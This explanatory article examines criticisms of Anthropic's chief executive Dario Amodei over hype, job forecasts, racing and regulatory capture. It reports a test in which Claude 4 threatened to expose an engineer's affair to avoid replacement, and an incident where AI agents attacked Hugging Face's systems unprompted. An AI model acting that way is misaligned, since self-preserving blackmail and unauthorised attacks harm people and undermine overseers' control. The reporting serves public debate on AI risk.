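# Criticisms of Dario Amodei: hype, hypocrisy and regulatory capture

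## What has Dario Amodei said, and who accuses him of what?

Dario Amodei is an American AI researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He has warned for years that AI could cost many people their jobs and could cause a catastrophe if its developers lose control of it. Anthropic meanwhile builds some of the most capable AI models in the world. Critics accuse him of exaggerating AI's powers to raise money, of speeding up a race that he calls dangerous, and of seeking laws that would shield Anthropic from competitors. The last accusation is one of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's work on AI risk "gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

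### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medical research. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how machine-learning systems can do harm by accident, and joined OpenAI, where he led safety research and helped develop a method for training models on human judgements of their behaviour. His last post there was vice-president of research, according to the investment site inter.capital. He and several later co-founders of Anthropic were among the first to document "scaling laws", the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. Most of his forecasts are based on those laws.

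Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. They left OpenAI at least partly over concerns about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human abilities in all areas) and how OpenAI was operating, ITPro reported. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose. Anthropic (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

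Amodei argues that people who fear a technology can have a reason to found a company that builds it, because a careful and commercially successful company pushes its rivals to compete on safety. He calls this theory the race to the top. For example, when a job candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, those companies take much more interest in the practice. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he gave the example of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a published document which sets out the safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases more capable models. He said other companies followed within months.

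Amodei concedes that the theory has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Nearly all criticism of Anthropic's conduct is about how serious that drawback is.

### What he has said

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so different models qualify each year. Amodei's own term, "powerful AI", refers to a fixed threshold, which he defined in an October 2024 essay and repeated word for word in 2026. Powerful AI is a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Its developer can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He summarizes this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

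Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly hopeful. In it, he denied being a "doomer" and wrote that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI could be. He summarized his basic prediction as AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10.

In May 2025, Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said companies and governments should stop "sugar-coating" this.

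Critics most often quote *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI's dangers that Amodei published in January 2026. It sorts the risks into five groups: AI that acts against human wishes, misuse by terrorists and other small groups, seizure of power by states or companies, economic disruption, and unforeseen indirect effects. Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away but could take considerably longer. He based the shorter estimate partly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a loop that can accelerate. He said AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and so was already helping to build its successors.

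In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei called for binding tests of frontier models, modeled on aviation safety, and for a government power to block releases. Until then, Anthropic had mainly supported laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei also answered complaints about his tone, writing that he warned about jobs so that people could prepare and was not trying to be a "prophet of doom".

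*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Amodei called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, which he calls pacing and distinguishes from a halt. His reasons were that recursive self-improvement had begun speeding up progress across the industry around the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He committed Anthropic to giving outside safety testers, called embedded evaluators, access like that of employees. The sequel, in November, outlined five principles for a law and repeated his view that a pause in AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable".

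Amodei has been consistent about the technology but much less consistent about what to do about it. His definition of powerful AI has not changed since 2024. But in January 2026 he called the idea of "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology" untenable, and eight months later he was asking for a slowdown. The change is smaller than it sounds, since the January essay already allowed for "a slight moderation" if export controls on chips held China back. He explains the rest by saying that extra time has become useful. He argues that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. That explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic also had much more to protect by September.

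### The commercial stakes

In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, surpassing OpenAI's for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to the amended securities filing cited in Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The filing also shows an operating loss of $567 million and about $895 billion in spending commitments, most of it for computing and infrastructure. A company with commitments that large needs investors and customers to keep believing that AI will become far more capable.

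Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offer price of $83 was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion before costs. Anthropic said seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the listing the largest initial public offering in history.

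Exaggeration could therefore bring in a great deal of money, but parts of the record fit poorly with the suspicion that this is Amodei's motive. He was writing about AI risk five years before Anthropic existed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, had serious objections to Amodei's January 2026 essay, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he found it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". Amodei also says that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive, though the company still needs capital.

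In that essay, Amodei reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spoke up for AI regulation and export controls, at times against government policy. He offers this as proof that candour did not hurt the company. A critic can take the same figure as a sign that alarming talk is good for business.

Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) called this a striking admission. But the line is weak evidence of Amodei's beliefs or of hype, because investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had reason to include it whether or not he believes it, and whether or not it helps to sell shares.

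### The critics and their premises

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that current AI is much weaker than Amodei says. He argues that large language models, the kind of system behind Claude, don't understand the physical world and plan poorly, so building bigger ones will not produce a country of geniuses. In a footnote, Amodei also attributes to him the view that an AI model, like a robot vacuum cleaner, has nowhere to get dangerous impulses from. The two claims are separate, because someone could expect extremely capable AI and still think that it will do as its users ask.

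Advocates of a pause believe that AI is at least as dangerous as Amodei says, and conclude that he should stop building it. The best-known early call for a pause is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Some advocates believe that training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power. Amodei rejects this, saying that people have mistaken a loose conceptual argument for proof. He does accept that training is unpredictable enough to make dangerous behaviour a real possibility, which puts him somewhere between LeCun and the people who want him to close his laboratory.

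David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI policy, worries chiefly that heavy regulation would concentrate control of AI in a few large companies and the officials who oversee them. Some other investors share this worry. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. His accusation is about who gains from regulation and doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

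Some critics also accuse Amodei of hype without making a technical argument. Victor Tangermann, an editor at the news site Futurism, wrote in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human Civilization* that AI leaders have "a lot to gain" from frightening investors, and used Amodei's January 2026 essay as his example. The newsletter writer Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, described a "familiar critique" that combines two of the charges by claiming that Amodei stirs up public fear to protect his market position or slow his competitors. She did not believe it, and saw Amodei as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what he expects.

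The accusation of hype lends support to the accusation of regulatory capture. If the dangers are invented, a law against them imposes burdens and brings no benefits, and it is natural to ask whom it was meant to help. But the capture accusation doesn't depend on the hype accusation, because a law against a real danger can still burden small companies more than large ones. Whether Amodei is right about the risks therefore doesn't settle whether he is seeking favourable rules, and if he is wrong, he could be sincerely mistaken.

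The charge of hype conflicts with the demand that Amodei stop building AI, because his warnings cannot be both empty and a reason to stop. A critic can still make both charges by applying them to different warnings, for instance by saying that the job forecast is inflated but the risk of losing control of AI is real. Each claim then needs its own evidence. A critic can also argue that either Amodei believes his warnings and should stop, or he does not and is misleading people. This argument doesn't require the critic to decide how dangerous AI is, but it omits the position Amodei claims to hold, which is that the danger is real and Anthropic's participation reduces it. The argument therefore works only if Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top" fails to reduce the danger.

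Amodei's opponents also hold conflicting positions. Investors who expect AI to transform the economy cannot rely much on LeCun's arguments, because if he is right about language models, many of their holdings are worth less than they paid. Sacks and the pause advocates both distrust Anthropic but want opposite remedies. A pause that bound every company would need a government able to inspect data centres and forbid training runs, which would concentrate power more than anything Amodei proposed in June 2026.

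Anthropic's gains from its chief executive's predictions do not show that they are hype, but they are a reason to check them more carefully than a disinterested observer's, against what AI systems and labour markets have done since he made them. The evidence on jobs so far is unfavourable to him. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. However, Amodei had said in January that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and the period covered by his May 2025 forecast runs to 2030.

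## Are his timelines and job warnings hype that serves Anthropic's fundraising?

Calling a forecast hype implies that it is wrong and that the forecaster makes it for money. A forecaster's motive doesn't determine whether he is right, so evidence for one claim does little to establish the other. Amodei usually attaches dates to his forecasts, which makes their accuracy easier to check than his motive.

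### The forecasts and their deadlines

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would soon write nearly all computer code. He was also "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel laureates within two to four years. Two months later he gave Axios his forecast about jobs, and a less famous one about how soon companies would move from mostly using AI to help employees to using it to do jobs outright.

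| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since October 2024 | Powerful AI as early as 2026 or 2027, possibly much later | End of 2027 for the early date | Open |
| March 2025, Council on Foreign Relations | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | June to September 2025 | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| Same interview | In twelve months AI "may" be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed for the industry as a whole |
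| Same interview | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open |
| May 2025, Axios | AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 at the latest | Open |
| Same interview | Companies' use of AI shifts from helping workers to doing the job, in "a couple of years or less" | May 2027 | Open |

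Amodei did not say whose code he meant. In January 2026, four months after the later deadline for 90%, he wrote only that AI was producing much of the code at Anthropic, where adoption should be about as fast as anywhere. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he was right about the direction but wrong about the date. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is small for a trend he has followed since 2019, but large for a forecast with a six-month deadline.

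The evidence is better for him on the forecasts that are still open. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, models will reach a 40-hour working week in about two months and four such weeks in about nine. Amodei defines powerful AI as handling tasks that last days or weeks, so 2027 is plausible on this measure. But METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and his definition covers everything a remote worker does.

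Claude has already exceeded most forecasters' expectations in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the work, and success in one field is not success in "most relevant fields", but the result makes it hard to call Amodei's view of the technology empty.

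Forecasters with nothing to sell made less accurate predictions about AI than company leaders did. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) and the public had underestimated AI progress by far. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd counted $100 billion by July. Even so, the company leaders erred in the direction you would expect from people selling AI, and so did Amodei on code.

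### The dispute over jobs

Amodei could be right about capabilities and wrong about employment, because a model that can do a job doesn't replace anyone until an employer decides to use it that way. In April 2026 LeCun attacked a clip of Amodei on Fox News. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* quotes Amodei as predicting there that half of several kinds of job would be "completely wiped out" within one to five years, which is stronger wording than the "could" in Axios. When someone pointed out that the clip was six months old, LeCun answered that it was "still wrong, destructive, and dangerous".

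LeCun explained why in May, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*. He said that AI executives have a "vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, and that the effect of AI on labour is a question for economists. He called the idea that AI will erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid", arguing that new technologies have historically taken about 15 years to deliver their productivity gains and that new jobs have replaced the old ones. He also said that AI was "still not very good at reasoning". That remark looks wrong six months later, but his argument about slow adoption doesn't depend on it.

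If a commercial interest disqualified a forecaster, it would disqualify LeCun and Jensen Huang as well as Amodei. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building AI systems meant to overcome the limits he sees in language models. Huang sells the chips on which most of the industry runs. When reporters asked him about the job forecast in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says and argued that "Whenever companies are more productive, they hire more people" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says*). He also accused Amodei of believing that only Anthropic should build AI, which Anthropic denied. By May 2026, Huang was complaining of a "God complex" among some chief executives and arguing that their warnings can create shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs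 have a ‘God complex’*).

Economists also disagree. In an April 2026 interview with Business Insider, Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, attributed such forecasts to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what is convenient (MIT, *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning*, 2026). But Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of 35 did in his time. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he reports that the reaction was mostly negative, including from friends and former colleagues, and says only that his view is "not so obviously wrong". His claim is about what AI could do in one office and does not include an estimate of how quickly employers will act on it.

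### What the employment data show

The most detailed American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which found no sign of widespread job displacement. The paper used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in the sample. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the group where a model could do the most work.

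Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the study's headline figure. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people, with little change in how many left, and it is widest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks.

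Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged around the pandemic, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Higher interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it persists when the researchers exclude technology firms.

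French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

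Canadian data give Amodei's warnings less support. A Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. A later study from the same agency, which Head Topics reported in November 2026, found that youth hiring was also falling in jobs with little exposure, which suggests a cause other than AI. The Bank of Canada did find a higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations, but attributed it to difficulty finding work, since job losses and departures had stayed about equal.

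Unemployment has barely moved. The US rate was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose tasks people often give to Claude, compared with other workers. But his measure misses graduates who have never had a job, because US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, reports that unemployment among all 20- to 24-year-olds, including new graduates, fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026, though this figure counts graduates as employed even if they are waiting tables.

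### What "half of entry-level jobs" would have to mean

Amodei's 50% could refer to jobs cut, vacancies never opened or tasks automated, and the three would look quite different in May 2030.

If he meant that jobs would be cut, entry-level office employment would have to fall to about half its May 2025 level. The payroll data are far from that. The gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, and at that rate it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Amodei would object to this straight-line projection. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that people misjudge exponential growth, because something that doubles every six months looks only one-sixteenth complete two years before it arrives. But the gap grew by 15 points in the 32 months to July 2025 and by 4 in the next 11, so its growth has slowed slightly rather than accelerated.

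His warning fits the evidence best if it is about vacancies that never open. In the Axios article, employers first stop creating jobs, then stop refilling the ones people leave, and only then replace employees with AI. The American and French figures both look like the early part of that sequence. For the warning to prove right on this reading, hiring into entry-level office jobs would have to fall to about half its 2025 level by May 2030, and fall much further than hiring into jobs that AI can't do.

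Amodei's prediction about jobs would be easiest to fulfil if it meant only that AI would automate tasks. AI could do half the work in entry-level jobs while the same people stayed in them, and records of how companies use AI would provide the evidence. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* describes this as likely, saying that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Press reports switch between automating tasks and eliminating jobs. Axios wrote that AI could "wipe out" half of entry-level office jobs, but Nolan's account of Huang's response to the prediction says "automate".

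Amodei has also shifted his emphasis a little. At an Anthropic event for the financial industry in May 2026, on stage with the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presents this as a change of story and asks whether new evidence or political convenience explains it. But Amodei had already told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that programmers would become more productive as long as AI left them some of the work, and that AI would eventually take over those "little islands" too. In May 2026 he stressed the reassuring part of that argument, with a caveat that AI's speed could bring "big disruption", and in June he again said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the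 technology".

His unemployment figure is much harder to reinterpret. A rate of 10% would be more than double the present one, and automation inside jobs that people keep would not produce it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), by economists at Anthropic's own institute and elsewhere, models three paths to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed only in the extreme one, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. So Amodei's forecast needs something close to the extreme path. If unemployment is 5% in May 2030, he will have been wrong, even if half of entry-level tasks have been automated.

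### Are the warnings advertising?

A frightening warning can work as an advertisement, because a buyer may infer that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity can also do office work. A reputation for caution helps sales more directly, since a bank wants a reliable product. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that the company's focus on safety was helping it win over big business.

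In April 2026 Sacks and LeCun accused Anthropic of using the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview as marketing. An honest warning may read just like a sales pitch, because describing what a model could do in the wrong hands also shows how capable it is. Disclosures that would put customers off are better evidence of whether a company's warnings are sincere. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude 4, in a test, had threatened to expose an engineer's extramarital affair to avoid being replaced. Even if this made the model look clever, few companies would use it to sell an office assistant.

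When the Council's president raised the cynical view that the mission "is all marketing", Amodei pointed to choices that had cost Anthropic money. He said it had paid for research into how models work internally for about four years before that research had any commercial value, and had held back the first Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. These examples are evidence of his sincerity, but they date from before Anthropic had much revenue to protect.

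The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), defends AI companies with three arguments. The first is that experts with no stake in the companies also fear extinction. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, both began warning the public in 2023. This evidence refutes the idea that AI companies invented the fear of extinction, but it has no bearing on the warnings about entry-level jobs, which the survey figures he cites do not cover.

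Amodei also argues that his concern about AI predates Anthropic. A 62-page record of a conversation in October 2013 shows him discussing the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, and others. He did not work in technology then, and Anthropic was founded more than seven years later. By 2017 he was worrying on a podcast about an arms race between AI developers. These early concerns are very hard to explain as a plan to sell shares in 2026. But his job forecast dates from 2025, when he had a company to finance, and he could sincerely have held his fears for years and still give them dates that happen to suit him.

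Alexander also argues that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". A letter from the Republican senator Bernie Moreno, sent on 5 October 2026, supports his argument. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quotes Moreno asking how Amodei could invite Americans to invest while warning that the product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". The senator cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead. Other critics say the warnings attract money, but Moreno feared they would scare ordinary savers. Six weeks later, investors paid more than the planned price range for Anthropic's shares. The warnings evidently did not deter them, though the price doesn't show whether the warnings helped.

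The plot is implausible, but a sincere belief can still be profitable, and none of Alexander's arguments addresses that. Acemoglu's explanation doesn't require dishonesty, and neither does selection. Investors give the most money to founders who expect the most from AI, so the people who end up running AI companies will tend to predict early dates even if they are all honest. A reader could reasonably add a year or two to Amodei's dates for these reasons, but by Todd's count, dismissing the dates would have been a worse mistake over the past 18 months.

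Amodei has made at least one proposal that would cost him money, though only if it were enacted. He suggested to Axios a "token tax" that would pass perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue to the government for redistribution, and said it was "not in my economic interest". On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, the tax would be about $510 million, nearly as much as its operating loss.

In the same interview, he said that people who accuse him of hyping AI should ask, "what if they're right?" That is a fair argument for preparing, since preparation can be worthwhile even if mass unemployment is unlikely, and in June 2026 he gave preparation as his reason for warning about jobs. But it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, and it doesn't address LeCun's complaint that reading about lost jobs and human extinction has left some high school students depressed. In August he offered a different explanation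 for the public's distrust of AI, that the industry has not yet delivered the benefits. That may well be true, but in saying so he also concedes that the industry has promised more than it has delivered so far.

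## Does Anthropic speed up the race that Amodei warns about?

The more sincere Amodei's warnings are, the more he needs to justify building the technology he warns about. Critics of Anthropic's conduct mostly accept that he means what he says, but they dispute that the company's participation in the AI race makes anyone safer.

### The argument for building at the frontier

Amodei assumes that others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. He argues that a careful company working with the most capable models can learn how to make them safe, and can press its rivals to adopt better practices through the race to the top. In his view, if it abstained, less careful firms or authoritarian states would take its place. Anthropic has called this "a calculated bet" in a statement quoted by the legal-affairs site Lawfare.

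The argument also depends on Anthropic reducing the risk by more than it adds by speeding everyone up. Amodei believes that it does, and cites occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead. He has also said that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop".

LeCun rejects the premise that language models are on the way to becoming dangerously powerful. In 2025 he wrote on Threads that a "doomer" who keeps working on artificial general intelligence is either dishonest or convinced that only he is enlightened enough to have it. He added that Amodei was mostly deluded about how powerful and dangerous current systems are. Amodei's argument answers the accusation of dishonesty, because someone can build a dangerous thing in the honest belief that others would build it worse. It answers the accusation of superiority less well, because it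 works only if Anthropic really is more careful than its competitors, which is Anthropic's own judgement of itself.

Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner against the AI race, accepts the danger but disputes that it would have come anyway. In a 2025 history he called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists". Several of them worked at OpenAI on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the models that showed what scale could do, and then set up Anthropic to compete with OpenAI. On his account, they helped create the race that they now give as their reason for taking part. The argument is good for 2019 to 2021 but weaker for 2026, when OpenAI, Google and several Chinese laboratories would carry on without Anthropic.

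*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a company that races in order to lead the race to the top also gives its rivals a reason to race. The rivals copy some of its safety practices, but they also hurry towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practice is "woefully inadequate". He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, saying only that the effect is somewhat weaker. If the difference is small, it is hard to see why Anthropic needs to lead.

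### The promise to halt

All of this assumes that Anthropic will stay careful even when that costs it money. Mikhail Samin, who works on AI governance, argued in 2025 that nothing in the company's structure guarantees this. Anthropic's main safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can choose most of its directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Samin concluded that outsiders who trust Anthropic's promises are relying on its leaders' goodwill.

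In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not meet the safety standards it had set for them. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 it added a broader exception, under which it might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

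Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to halt. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take on its own from those it recommends to the whole industry, and promises to publish safety goals and regular risk reports. It would still delay development if it had a clear lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

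The charge of a broken promise is fair. A commitment to stop matters most when stopping requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment on the ground that the sacrifice had become too large. The reasoning was not new in 2026. Amodei and his colleagues founded the company on it, so they could have applied it in 2023 and not made the promise. In Anthropic's defence, it made the change in public, and a pledge that its leaders no longer meant to keep would have protected nobody. But the remaining pledge will rarely apply, because Amodei himself says that American AI companies are seldom more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

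### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

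*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He described Anthropic as "locked in a race to get there first" because its staff believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Amodei makes the same argument himself, and Coxon used it to explain why the race continues.

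Coxon had joined Anthropic only in July, so he knew much less about it than about OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, gave better evidence in his reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

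Amodei then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Paddo points out that the two men agree about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested that the solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", whereas Amodei, in his essay of the same week, ruled out halting technical progress.

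Hubinger's reply also raises a question about Amodei's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely. Not yet having a plan for building it safely is different from knowing that it cannot be done, so Amodei can continue without breaking his promise. But he has not said what evidence would persuade him to stop, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the condition has been met.

### From "extreme position" to a conditional pause

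Around 2024 Amodei called pausing AI development the "most extreme" version of an "extreme position", according to *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a June 2026 article by ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. Before the article came out, Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and many news outlets had reported this as a call for a pause. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development* did so, but it also included the company's warning that if only one developer stopped, its rivals would race ahead.

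ControlAI was right about the wording, because wanting an option to exist is different from asking anyone to use it. When CNN asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether the industry should slow down, he answered, "We're going to keep building it." ControlAI also accused Anthropic of being deliberately vague so that worried voters and eager investors could each hear what they wanted, and predicted that the company's actions would change little.

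In September Amodei called for a slowdown, arguing that researchers could now make good use of the time. He compared studying the dangers of AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but said that with current models even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet.

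His account of 2023 is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about politics. He lists time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now, and legislators did not need more capable models to start that debate in 2023.

On 30 November Amodei still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Six days later he wrote on X that the United States should not pause unless China did too. He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low", "but we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). Betz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei wants any such freeze to be verifiable. The two statements are partly consistent, because a verified freeze that included China would meet one of his November objections, that authoritarian states might build AI first.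 But he had also objected that a pause would delay AI's benefits, which counts against a global pause at least as much as a national one. He has therefore moved towards a demand he had already heard in March 2026, when a group called Stop the AI Race protested outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and asked the heads of AI companies to commit to pausing if every other major laboratory did.

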